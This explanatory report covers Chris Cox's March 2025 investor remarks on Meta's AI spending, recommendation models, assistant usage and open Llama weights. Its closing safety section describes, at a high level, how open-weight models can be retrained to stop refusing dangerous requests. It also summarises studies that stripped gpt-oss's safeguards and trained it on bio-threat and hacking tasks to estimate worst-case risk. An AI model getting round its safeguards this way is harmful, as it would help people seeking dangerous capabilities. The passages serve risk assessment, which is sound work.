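# Chris Cox's Morgan Stanley conference remarks on Meta's AI strategy (March 2025)

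## Who spoke for Meta in 2024 and 2025, and what the record is

On 5 March 2025 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, took questions from the stage about the company's work on artificial intelligence at Morgan Stanley's Technology, Media & Telecom Conference. At this yearly event in San Francisco, the bank interviews executives of large companies before an audience of investors. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Cox explained why the company was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and why it published its AI models for anyone to download.

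Cox joined Facebook in 2005, a year after it launched, as its thirteenth software engineer. He helped build the first version of News Feed and became chief product officer in 2014, according to *Chris Cox*, his biography on Meta's website. By March 2025 he ran all the main apps, including the text-based network Threads, as well as the generative AI, AI research and privacy organisations. He told the audience that building the generative AI team now took almost all of his time. He was therefore describing his own teams, so he knew their plans first-hand and had reason to present them well. These responsibilities are as of March only, because by July Meta had regrouped its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta, 2025).

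A large language model learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, and its weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Llama is Meta's family of such models, first released in 2023. It is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run the model under Meta's licence. Meta usually calls these releases open source, although stricter definitions of that term also require a free licence and information about the training data. Cox used both terms, at one point in the same sentence. In 2026 Meta followed Llama with Muse, a family that has both closed and open-weight members. Meta AI is the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a product rather than a model.

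Developers begin building a language model with pre-training, the most general stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data. Later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to produce an output. Companies do most of this work on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics. Meta also needs GPUs for its recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and ads each person sees. Spending on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets is called capital expenditure.

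*Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025), a transcript on the financial site Investing.com, is the fullest account of the interview. Cox said that Meta would spend $60–65 billion that year, "a lot of" it on AI infrastructure, and that it would find uses for the GPUs whatever the balance between pre-training and post-training. He said that developers had downloaded Llama more than 800 million times and that Meta AI had 700 million monthly users, making it the most used assistant by that measure. He said the upcoming Llama 4 would reason, operate tools such as a web browser, and take in speech and images directly. He also said that openness helped Meta hire, that making money from conversations with Meta AI was not yet a priority, and that people would need to be patient with the technology.

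### The dates and the speakers

Meta sent different people to this conference in 2024 and 2025. On 29 February 2024, it announced that Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, would speak on 6 March at 11 a.m. Pacific time (Meta, 2024). On 27 February 2025, it announced that Cox would speak on 5 March at 9:15 a.m. (Meta, 2025). The two press releases have the same headline and almost the same wording, so they are easy to confuse.

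Meta's choice of speaker follows no fixed pattern. It sent its finance chief, Susan Li, and its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, in 2023 (Meta, 2023), and Li again in 2026 (Meta, 2026). Alison, who joined in 2010, had a much narrower job than Cox. Meta's *Head of Facebook* lists News Feed, Groups, Video, Marketplace and other parts of the Facebook app, and does not mention language models or AI research.

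Other records agree with the announcements. In the opening lines of GuruFocus' *Meta Platforms Inc at Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference Transcript* (2024), the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak welcomes Alison on 6 March 2024, at an hour that matches Meta's notice. The site's index, *Meta Platforms Inc (META) Transcripts*, lists only that session between the earnings calls of February and April 2024. An index could miss an event, but there is no sign elsewhere of Cox appearing at the 2024 conference. Cox's interview dates from 2025, because he said in it that Meta had released Llama 3 "last April", and that release was in April 2024.

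Cox did speak in public in the spring of 2024, on a 9 April panel at Meta's London offices with Nick Clegg, then the president of global affairs, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, as reported in City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can't be kept*. Clegg said the first Llama 3 models would appear within a month. Cox said Llama 3 would power several Meta products, according to Computing's *Meta confirms initial release of Llama 3 LLM within weeks*.

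### Why the year matters

Meta had not yet released Llama 3 when Alison spoke. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said on 18 January 2024 that training had begun. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, reported the announcement and a reorganisation that combined FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, with the newer group that built generative AI products. On the earnings call of 1 February, Zuckerberg said that Llama 3 "is training now and is looking great so far". On the same call, Li listed working towards its launch among the year's priorities.

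Zuckerberg also gave a target for computing power in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He expected the company to have about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, or the equivalent of about 600,000 counting its other chips. The H100 was then the most advanced GPU that Nvidia sold in volume. Kahn cites an analysts' estimate that Meta received 150,000 of them during 2023. Zuckerberg explained the target partly by Meta's experience with Reels, its short-video product. The company had at first built too few GPU clusters for Reels, and he then decided to build enough for Reels and one more AI service of the same size. He added that developers had been training leading language models on roughly ten times as much computing power each year, and that Meta was already doing research for Llama 5, 6 and 7.

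Li put capital expenditure for 2024 at $30–37 billion, after raising the top of the range by $2 billion. The money was for servers, "including both AI and non-AI hardware", and data centres. She said the increase reflected a changing view of how much capacity future models and products would need, and the supply of equipment would also affect where in the range spending fell.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, six weeks after Alison's talk. The company introduced it as an openly available model and said more sizes and capabilities would follow (Meta, 2024). Goldman (2024) covered the launch for Fortune in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*.

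In January 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that a small version of Llama 4 had finished pre-training. He said his goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and his goal for Llama 4 was to lead (Meta, 2025). Five weeks later Cox repeated that the smaller model had finished pre-training and declined to give a release date. He described an effort to give much smaller models the ability of the large Llama 3 models, so that they could run cheaply and quickly on a single machine or on a device.

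Several of Cox's remarks would have been wrong a year earlier. Meta had not yet finished training the models he planned to compress. The assistant he said had 700 million monthly users was still new, and Li said in February 2024 that Meta had fully rolled it out only in the United States, at the end of 2023. The spending would also have been far too high, because the bottom of the 2025 range was twice the bottom of the 2024 range.

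### The transcripts and recordings

Meta seems to provide transcripts of its earnings calls but not of its conference talks. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Meta (2024) promised to post transcripts of that day's calls with analysts on its investor site. For Cox's and Alison's interviews, it promised a live audio webcast and a replay, and it does not appear to have published its own transcript of either. Meta's *Goldman Sachs 2025 Communacopia and Technology Conference* (2025), the company's page for a similar event in September 2025, also links to a webcast and has no text. Companies could publish transcripts of their Morgan Stanley sessions, since Walmart's *2025 Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference* (2025) links to one for a session held the day after Cox's.

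The working text for Cox's remarks is therefore the Investing.com transcript, which has many mistakes. Meta AI appears as "NetAI", "MedAI" and "Med AI", Llama as "LAMA", and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as "by dance". A Chinese news app called "ChoCho" is almost certainly ByteDance's Toutiao. Readers can easily correct these errors, but others are more serious. When Cox is asked whether Meta AI might suggest running shoes to a runner, his answer in the transcript is that "the hard problem would be how to have it be annoying", where the sense plainly requires "not be annoying". Shortly before that, the transcript splits the interviewer's question and attributes part of it to Cox. The transcript does not name the interviewer.

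Investing.com produced its transcript page with the help of AI and had an editor review it. The bullet-point summary above the transcript is less reliable than the transcript itself. It assigns the whole $60–65 billion to AI infrastructure, whereas Cox had said "a lot of that". It also states that AI recommendations accounted for 30% of the posts people saw on Facebook and 50% of the content on Instagram. Those figures came from the interviewer, who was recalling what Meta had said the year before, and Cox neither confirmed nor updated them. Any quotation or number from this page needs checking against the transcript, including who said it.

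Two press reports partly confirm the transcript's wording. A CNBC story, carried as NBC Washington's *Meta product chief says Llama 4 will power AI agents*, quotes Cox on how much time people spend typing in what they read off an image. The quotation closely matches the transcript, except that the opening of one sentence is trimmed. Dataconomy's *Meta Llama 4 will let you talk to AI like never before* (2025) has his remark on native speech, "I think we are still wrapping our heads around how powerful that is", word for word. Both reports also agree with the transcript on what he promised for Llama 4. Neither corroborates the passages on hiring and openness, so the exact wording of those passages deserves a little more caution than their general meaning.

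Alison's talk is harder to consult because GuruFocus keeps its transcript behind a login after the first exchanges, which leaves press reports as the main open record. Quartz gives the longest account, and Engadget's *Facebook is using AI to supercharge the algorithm that recommends you videos* covers much of the same ground. The two reports share several nearly identical quotations and agree on the main result, a gain of 8 to 10 percent in Reels watch time with a new recommendation model. Quartz describes a test on Reels, whereas Engadget's reporter wrote that Facebook had already switched Reels to the new system. Neither report mentions Llama, but Alison may have discussed it, since both reporters chose to focus on recommendation.

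### What a talk to investors is evidence of

Cox's interview is good evidence of what Meta intended in March 2025 and of the reasons it was willing to give in public. Meta announced the session in advance, webcast it, and cited Regulation FD, the US rule against giving important news to some investors before others, in its notice. An executive in that position has strong legal and commercial reasons not to misstate a plan outright. But the interviewer began by reading a warning that forward-looking statements were based on that day's assumptions, that actual results could differ materially, and that Meta had no obligation to update the statements.

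The interview gives little basis for judging whether the plans were sound. Some of Cox's claims could be checked at the time: Meta had already announced the spending range, and his account of Llama 4's progress matched what Zuckerberg had told analysts in January. But he gave no figure to support his claim that buyers of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses kept using them at a "really, really, really healthy" rate. He also called Meta AI the most used assistant without saying who had counted or how a user was defined.

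Stated reasons can also have more than one audience. Kahn read Zuckerberg's January 2024 chip targets as a message to researchers Meta wanted to hire, since GPUs were scarce and people who train models want access to them. Cox's remarks on openness, which he himself tied to recruitment, may also have been aimed at potential hires. That would not make them insincere, but they do not show whether openness brought Meta the benefits he described.

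Cox was wary of forecasts. He had been part of Stanford's AI laboratory when its driverless car won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race that the US military's research agency ran in 2005. He told the investors that everyone said then that self-driving cars were three to five years away.

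## Recommendation, computing power and the assistant: tests and company figures

The firmest evidence in either interview is an experiment that Alison described to investors in March 2024. He said Facebook had tried a new recommendation model on Reels, using the same data as the old one, and people had watched Reels for 8–10% longer. Cox described no comparable test a year later, but his case for buying so many GPUs depended on recommendation, because he expected ads and Reels to use any GPUs that language-model training did not need.

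### Alison's test and the shared model

Until then, Meta had built a separate recommendation model for each product, such as Reels, Groups and Feed. Alison described a plan to replace them in three phases, on a roadmap running to 2026, according to ETCentric's *Meta Building Giant AI Model to Power Entire Video Ecosystem*. Engineers first moved the existing systems from CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, to GPUs, according to PYMNTS. During 2023 they worked on one architecture that could serve every product and tested it on Reels. The third phase, under way when Alison spoke, was to extend the model to all of Facebook's video and then to Feed. Android Central's *Meta working on generative AI model to power Reels and more* explained that an interest someone showed in Reels would then also shape their Feed.

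Because the test kept the data the same, more data cannot explain the gain. Alison concluded that the architecture was "learning from the data much more efficiently than the previous generation". That may be right, but the new model may also have used more computing power, and the test does not separate the two effects. The test also covered only one product, so it gives no evidence on whether one model for all products beats several new ones. Quartz did not report how many people took part or how long the test ran.

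About a week before the talk, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, described a model of this general kind that they had built at Meta. The paper does not mention Alison's test, and Quartz does not name the paper's model, so the test may have involved a different system. The paper is still the best public account of how such a model works.

Older recommendation models rely on thousands of features, many of which engineers design by hand, such as how often a person has clicked on travel videos. Zhai and colleagues instead put a person's history into one sequence, in order of time: an item, the person's response to it, the next item, the next response. To rank a candidate video, the model estimates

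p(aₙ₊₁ | Φ₀, a₀, Φ₁, a₁, …, Φₙ, aₙ, Φₙ₊₁),

where each Φ is an item and each a is a response, such as a like, a skip or a complete viewing. Suppose someone finishes two cooking videos and skips a football clip. The model treats each candidate as the next item in that history and estimates how the person would respond to it, and the system uses those estimates to choose what to show.

The recommendation model predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Ordinary language models do poorly at this task without further training. In slides for a July 2024 conference talk, Zhai and colleagues cite a score of 6.91 for one such model on a standard film-recommendation test, compared with 18.9 for the best specialised system.

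The common format lets a video watched in Reels and a post liked in Feed join the same sequence, and Zhai and colleagues expected this to lead to general models for recommendation, search and ads. The format also reduces the computation needed for training, because the model learns from a prediction at every item in a single pass through a person's history, whereas the usual method processes the history again for each item shown.

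Zhai and colleagues tested their ranking model on an unnamed platform with billions of users, giving different groups of people different models. Their model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%, compared with a production system that hundreds of people had refined over several years. Their abstract gives only the 12.4% figure. Watch time seems closer to consumption than to engagement, so that figure does not confirm Alison's result.

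Meta soon began the extension that Alison had promised. In April 2024 Facebook launched a single player for Reels, longer videos and live video in the United States and Canada. Susan Li said on Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the player was "increasingly powered by our next generation ranking architecture", presumably the one Alison had described. Machine Learning at Scale's *A Blueprint for Scaling Recommender Systems* summarises a later Meta design that keeps some separation between products. In this design, one large model learns from each person's whole history, and small models adapt what it has learned to Reels or Feed.

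Alison also said that Reels took about a third of video time on Facebook, and that video took just over half of all time there. Reels was therefore about a sixth of the total (1/3 × 1/2), so an 8–10% gain in Reels time adds about 1.3–1.7% to all time on Facebook. Seven weeks later Li put video at more than 60% of time, which would raise the result to 1.6–2.0% if Reels' share of video had not changed. These figures assume that the extra viewing replaces no other time on Facebook. If half of it replaced time on other parts of the app, the first estimate would fall to 0.7–0.8%.

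An estimate based on Investment Wiki's notes would be twice as large, because the notes put Reels at a third of all Facebook time. They also misdate the talk to 2023.

### Watch time, sharing and recommended posts

Extra watch time is worth money to Meta because it leaves room for more ads, but it is weak evidence that viewers are better off. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists expected watch time among the main predictions used to choose videos, so a gain in watch time partly means that the system got better at its own target. People also watch out of habit, or sit through a misleading video to see how it ends. Li nonetheless told analysts in April 2024 that rising engagement showed people "finding added value" in recommended content.

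Meta's engineers later moved some way towards the sceptical view. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, and using the answers alongside behavioural data. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that more than half of the interests they identified were wrong.

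Cox preferred to look at sharing. He told the investors that it was improving on "even a sharper curve" than Reels itself, but gave no numbers. He also said that people talk to friends about videos that amuse or move them. Sharing is a deliberate act, so it is less likely to be done out of habit than watching for another minute. But people also share things that anger them, and Meta's engineers list shares, likes and watch time among the signals that "can be noisy".

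Both shares of recommended content that the interviewer quoted to Cox come from Zuckerberg's remarks on the earnings call of 24 April 2024. He said that the recommendation system delivered about 30% of posts in the Facebook feed, double the share of a couple of years before, and that the recommended share on Instagram had passed 50% for the first time. According to the Investment Wiki notes, Alison had apparently given the Facebook figure in March. Zuckerberg also said on the April call that Reels took up 50% of time on Instagram, which is easy to confuse with the figure for recommended content.

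These shares measure what Meta shows people, and the company could raise them by showing fewer posts from friends, whether or not users liked the result. An experiment is more informative, even if it counts only views or minutes. Social Media Today reported that Meta credited ranking changes in the last quarter of 2025 with 7% more views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook.

### Cox's case for the GPUs

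The interviewer asked Cox how Meta had arrived at $65 billion, given the disagreement over whether progress would come from pre-training or post-training. Cox said Meta did not need to know which. The teams working on ads, Reels and research all wanted GPUs, and "there's plenty of teams waiting" for them. Methods were changing quickly at both stages of training, so Meta wanted the freedom to adjust. His answer gives a reason to expect that the chips would be used, but it does not explain why Meta settled on $65 billion rather than half that, and he did not try to derive the figure.

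Later evidence supports Cox on ads' demand for computing power. Meta (2025) described an ads model that is as large as a big language model and is trained on thousands of GPUs. Meta's *2026* (2026) attributes a 3.5% increase in ad clicks on Facebook in the fourth quarter of 2025 to improvements in the company's ads systems, including a new model that uses longer histories of behaviour. However, Meta called that model "more efficient", so the gain did not come only from more hardware.

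Zhai and colleagues offer a way to estimate what extra computing power is worth in recommendation. Their model kept improving across a thousandfold range of training computation, whereas the older kind stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters (that is, weights). They fitted a curve to the ranking results:

NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

Here NE, or normalised entropy, measures prediction error, and C is the computation spent on training per day. Doubling C lowers the error by 0.0053 × ln 2, or about 0.0037. They say that a fall of 0.001 generally raises a main product measure by 0.5%, so doubling C would raise it by roughly 1.8%. This conversion is crude. For their own live test, it gives about half the actual gain in engagement and twice the actual gain in consumption. Whatever the exact figure, each further gain of the same size requires twice as much computation as the last. Recommendation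 can therefore use a great many GPUs, but each additional one improves the results less.

The same chips can run language models and recommendation models, but engineers have to rearrange the memory and software to move them from one job to the other. Language models mostly fill a GPU's memory with their parameters. Recommendation models train on large batches of examples, and the intermediate results take up much of the memory. They also need huge tables of items. Zhai and colleagues calculate that a table for 10 billion items would take 60 terabytes during training. The researchers had to redesign their model and move part of this data out of GPU memory.

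Data centres are less flexible still, because a company fixes their size and location years ahead. Cox said Meta was designing one to draw two gigawatts, compared its area to Manhattan's, and presented it as part of what Meta needed "to train at the Frontier". Recommendation could use some of that capacity, though Zhai and colleagues needed only 64 to 256 H100s for each job in their tests. A site this large makes most sense if Meta keeps needing it to train large language models or serve them to users. Some of Meta's planned capacity would not be ready until 2027 or later, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026).

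Zuckerberg made a broader version of Cox's argument in October 2025. He said that if advanced AI took longer than he hoped, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business, which could profitably use "much more compute than we've been able to throw at it". In the worst case, he said, the company would have built too early and would grow into the capacity, according to Finviz's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making a Wild Bet on AI*. This is plausible for buildings, but chips lose value even when unused. Meta (2026) named depreciation among the infrastructure costs behind most of its expected growth in expenses that year.

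Meta's own chips offer less of this flexibility. The company designs the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) series, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips. Cox divided their possible work into four jobs: training and inference for recommendation, and training and inference for generative AI. By March 2025 Meta used the chips at scale only for recommendation inference, where they choose the ad or video to deliver. He said this lowered costs but did not say by how much, and he called the first generation "a big success".

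Recommendation was a sensible place to start because Meta does an enormous amount of it every day and knows exactly what the chip must do. A chip designed for that one job is cheaper because it is less general, so Meta could not switch it to training language models if it ran short of chips for that work. According to Quartr, a year later Meta was deploying the chips at scale for ranking and recommendation, but training AI models on them was still a plan.

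### Spending and cash

By October 2025, Meta expected capital expenditure of $70–72 billion for the year, above the range Cox had quoted (Newsday, 2025). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a forecast of $135–145 billion for 2026, more than twice Cox's range, after Meta raised the bottom of that forecast by $5 billion in October.

The effect is clearest in free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. The table uses figures from Meta and Gerut, in billions of dollars.

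| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| July–September 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, cash from operations grew by about $3 billion, while capital expenditure grew by more than $15 billion. Meta has also borrowed heavily. It had $18.4 billion of debt at the end of March 2024, and Meta (2026) reported $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026. Gerut reports that Meta also planned to create a new class of stock and to move money from its virtual-reality division into AI.

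Profit is a less reliable guide to the cost of AI in that quarter because Meta took a $10 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. Meta (2026) reported that operating income fell 37% from a year earlier to $13.0 billion. Without the charge, Gerut notes, it would have been $22.9 billion, higher than the year before.

Advertising revenue from Meta's apps rose 26% in the same quarter, to $63.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each on average. Better recommendation and targeting probably contributed to both increases, but so did ordinary demand from advertisers. The revenue figures don't show how much each contributed, or whether a smaller buildout would have produced nearly the same growth. Meta had not given a capital expenditure range for 2027.

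### The assistant's users and revenue

Cox's figure of 700 million monthly users for Meta AI owed much to Meta's decision to put the assistant inside apps people already used, most commonly WhatsApp, so they did not have to install anything. The assistant also summarised some search results in Facebook and Instagram, and Cox did not say whether people who read these summaries counted as users. In a monthly count, a person who asks one question also counts the same as a person who talks to the assistant every day.

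Meta AI's growth closely followed its rollout. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said that tens of millions of people had tried it, as the company was adding it to search and launching it in more countries. Eleven months later Cox put the number of users at 700 million. That was less than a quarter of the 3.2 billion people who, by Meta's estimate, used at least one of its apps each day in early 2024, though the assistant was not available to all of them. By March 2026 it had more than 1 billion users, according to Quartr, "despite not being on a state-of-the-art model", so convenience must explain much of that total.

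Cox sorted uses of the assistant into two broad kinds. On Facebook and Instagram, people asked about what they were looking at, such as a news story, the Oscars or a meme they were embarrassed not to understand, which he called "search two point zero". He was more interested in long conversations, in which the assistant would learn over years what a person cared about. He described his 10-year-old son discussing a Dungeons & Dragons character with it in the car. Cox also recalled a surge in India around Valentine's Day, when people discovered they could put themselves into AI-generated pictures and send them as cards. He concluded that communities find uses a company would not think of. The examples are believable, but he did not say how common each use was.

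Newer figures are a better measure of habitual use. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up personal agents on Muse, Llama's successor, in the product's first month and a half, and about a quarter of them, roughly 2.5 million, used one on a given day. That is far smaller than the count for Meta AI, but each of these people had chosen to set the product up.

Cox said making money from conversations with Meta AI was "not a priority right now". He said Meta first had to work out how to bring things up at the right moment without annoying people. This matched what Zuckerberg had told investors in April 2024. He warned then of several years of investment before the new services became profitable, and compared the assistant to earlier products such as Stories and Reels, which Meta had made popular before it sold many ads in them. The comparison is only partly reassuring,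 because each answer from an assistant uses computing power whether or not an ad appears beside it.

Cox expected the first substantial revenue to come from businesses. About 4 million advertisers were already using generative AI to write text or make images for ads. Meta was also testing a service that let businesses use Llama to answer customers on WhatsApp or Messenger. Cox said hundreds of millions of businesses used WhatsApp to talk to customers, and many answered the same question hundreds of times. The interviewer put Meta's "other revenue", which came mainly from business messaging, at about $2 billion a year.

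By October 2026 Meta had described transaction fees, subscriptions and business services as possible sources of revenue from Muse, but EconoTimes reports that the company had not disclosed any standalone revenue or profit for it. In the third quarter of 2026, all of Meta's revenue apart from advertising in its apps came to about $1.5 billion, or 2% of the total. The assistant's revenue from anything except ads must have been less than that, because the figure also includes headsets, smart glasses and business messaging.

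## Cox's reasons for open models and the evidence for them

The interviewer asked Cox what Meta gained, apart from benefits to its own apps, by giving developers a leading model for free. Investors had been asking this for some time. Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital projects in 2024. Abhishek Nagaraj of Berkeley's business school told Fortune (2024) that giving Llama away was hard to justify on economic grounds alone, and he called the benefit of doing so "the big puzzle".

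### The business case

Cox began with the company's history, according to the transcript *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*. When he joined, engineers built everything on free software: the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP programming language. Meta later published its own software, including PyTorch, a toolkit that many AI developers use. This history helps explain why openness appeals to Meta's engineers, but it doesn't show that giving away an expensive model pays, since a company can use free software without publishing any.

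Cox's main reason for open models was hiring. He said that many of the best researchers and engineers want to work on open source, and that Meta wants the kind of people who built the company. Zuckerberg had made the same point to analysts in February 2024. The claim is plausible because researchers build their reputations on work that others can see and use. But neither man gave figures for job offers accepted or staff retained. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI were also hiring leading researchers in the same years, so openness was not necessary for recruitment, even if it helped Meta.

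Cox also expected outsiders to contribute improvements. He mentioned distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost. He also mentioned research contributions and better use of chips. If a developer publishes code that runs Llama faster on a particular chip, for example, Meta can use it for its own assistant, where a small saving on each answer adds up over hundreds of millions of users.

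The savings can be smaller than they first appear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes optimised code that made individual GPU operations 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 3% faster on one AMD chip. Meta's own engineers did that work, but outsiders' improvements would face the same limit because speeding up a few operations leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

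Cox compared these contributions to the development of Linux. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can submit the change, and everyone who installs the next version gets it. A developer who retrains Llama for legal work produces a different set of weights, which Meta can't combine with the original as easily. Meta and its competitors can all reuse published methods and the software for running the model.

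Cox's last reason was that wide use taught Meta how to build a model that works in many fields, which mattered most for Meta AI. He did not explain how Meta learned this. People who run Llama on their own computers don't send Meta their questions or the model's answers, so the company has to rely on published research, bug reports and whatever its partners choose to share. Meta can learn more directly from people using AI inside its own apps, and it could do so with a closed model too. In February 2024 Zuckerberg described feedback from hundreds of millions of these users as even more important than the initial training data.

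Zuckerberg had given two of Cox's reasons for openness, hiring and efficiency, on the call of 1 February 2024. He added that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other companies' innovations into its products (Meta, 2024). He also argued that openness did Meta little harm, because turning a model into a product takes a lot of work, Meta has data and product features that others lack, and other open models would exist anyway. Meta therefore published general infrastructure and kept its products proprietary.

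The argument about cost is the most persuasive part of either man's case. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so giving Llama away does not undercut its main business the way giving away its best model would undercut OpenAI's. This holds only while Meta has no large business selling access to its models, and it does not recover the cost of training them. Other open models also weaken the argument about standards, because developers with good alternatives are less likely to settle on Llama. Zuckerberg pointed to DeepSeek and other Chinese models in Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. As another reason for openness, he said that building on other companies' closed platforms had made Meta more willing to invest in open ones.

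Part of Cox's answer had little to do with openness. He moved on to advertisers' use of generative AI and the prospect of automatically translating a business's videos and matching lip movements to the new language. Meta runs these tools itself and could offer them using a model whose weights it kept private. They also belong to the core business, which the interviewer had asked him to leave aside.

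### What the download figures show

Meta's executives saw wide distribution as an advantage in itself. In *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*, Hays (2024) reports that Manohar Paluri, a vice president of generative AI engineering, listed talent, computing power, data and distribution as the four things that successful models share. As evidence of distribution, Cox cited more than 800 million downloads, "which means a million a day".

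On 18 March, thirteen days later, Meta announced one billion Llama downloads. At a million downloads a day, the total would have grown by only 13 million in that time. Growing from 800 million to one billion would have taken about 15 million downloads a day.

Cox's daily rate looks like an average over Llama's whole life. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, about 740 days before the interview, and 800 million downloads over 740 days is 1.08 million a day. The recent rate was much higher. McKay reports in *Meta's Llama AI Model Hits 1 Billion Downloads* that Llama had 650 million downloads in December 2024. It reached 1 billion 77 to 107 days later, depending on the date in December, so it gained 3.3–4.5 million downloads a day.

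If downloads had grown at a steady pace, the count would have passed 800 million between mid-January and early February and been above 940 million when Cox spoke. His "over 800 million" would then have been true but at least a month out of date. Meta may instead have changed what it counted, for example by adding versions of Llama that other developers had modified. Cox did not define a download, so it is unclear from the figures alone which explanation is right.

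A download means that a person or program copied the model's files, whether or not anyone then used them. A developer who tries several sizes of Llama adds several downloads, and an automated test that fetches a fresh copy every night adds hundreds a year. The count can also understate use, because a company may download the weights once and serve millions of customers, and people who use Llama through a cloud provider don't need to download it. There is no reliable way to convert 800 million downloads into a number of users or to compare them with Meta AI's 700 million.

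The organisations Cox named are better evidence that people found Llama useful. He mentioned Zoom, Shopify, Spotify and the Mayo Clinic, and McKay adds AT&T and DoorDash. A list of names does not show how much these organisations used Llama, or whether they later switched to another model. The amount of text Llama processed each month, compared with rival models, would be a better measure of adoption.

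### Safety arguments for and against open weights

Cox mentioned safety only while explaining why openness helps Meta hire. He said many talented people think open development is right "for safety reasons, for geopolitical reasons, for auditability reasons". He gave no argument for that belief and described no safeguards. Hays reports that when Paluri was asked about safety on stage three months earlier, he talked about the benefits of open source instead, although news had come out that year of Chinese researchers using Llama to build a model for military use.

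The first serious argument for the belief is that researchers can inspect open models. With the weights, they can study a model's internal workings, test it without its maker's permission and publish results that others can repeat on exactly the same version. With a closed model, the company decides what outsiders may test and can change the model between experiments. However, researchers cannot read billions of weights like a computer program. They have to infer what the model might do from experiments, and they can miss things.

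Open weights also reduce the power a few companies have over everyone who depends on AI. A company that sells access through its own servers can raise the price, alter the model or cut off a customer, but it has no such control over a copy on the customer's own computer. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg later called balance of power the foundation of safety. However, open weights spread the ability to use and adapt a model more than the ability to create one, because training a leading model still takes data centres like those Cox described.

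The main objection is that the company loses control as well. When someone misuses a hosted model, its owner can close the account, block similar requests or withdraw the model. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw, Meta can release a corrected version, but anyone wanting to exploit it can keep the old one.

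Users who have a model's weights can also train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers usually teach these refusals to a finished model, which changes its behaviour more than its knowledge. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by October 2026 Meta's Alexandr Wang was giving security as one reason to keep the company's most advanced models closed.

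Supporters of open models reply that a model should be judged by the risk it adds. If people can get the same help from search engines, textbooks and older models, then one more model makes little difference, even if it answers every question. That standard is reasonable, but the result depends on what the new model is compared with. If each of ten successive models is 10% more useful to an attacker than the one before, each release adds little by itself, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as useful as the model that preceded the first (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

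### Two studies of the risk

OpenAI's researchers tried to measure the added risk before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that a skilled attacker would remove the safeguards and retrain the model, so they did the same to the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a test system to find hidden text.

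The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but not substantially.

This test is more useful than counting how often a model refuses, because its result holds even if someone removes the refusals. OpenAI had far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to push gpt-oss past o3 is real evidence about gpt-oss, but much weaker evidence about later open models, which are considerably more capable. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it used the study in deciding to release the model.

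O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, looked for a safeguard that retraining would not easily undo. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

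The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering may also be harder to apply to cybersecurity, where attackers need much of the same knowledge as ordinary programmers. The experiment used small models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many, and a model of that size might work out more of what its training data left out.

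### Meta's risk thresholds

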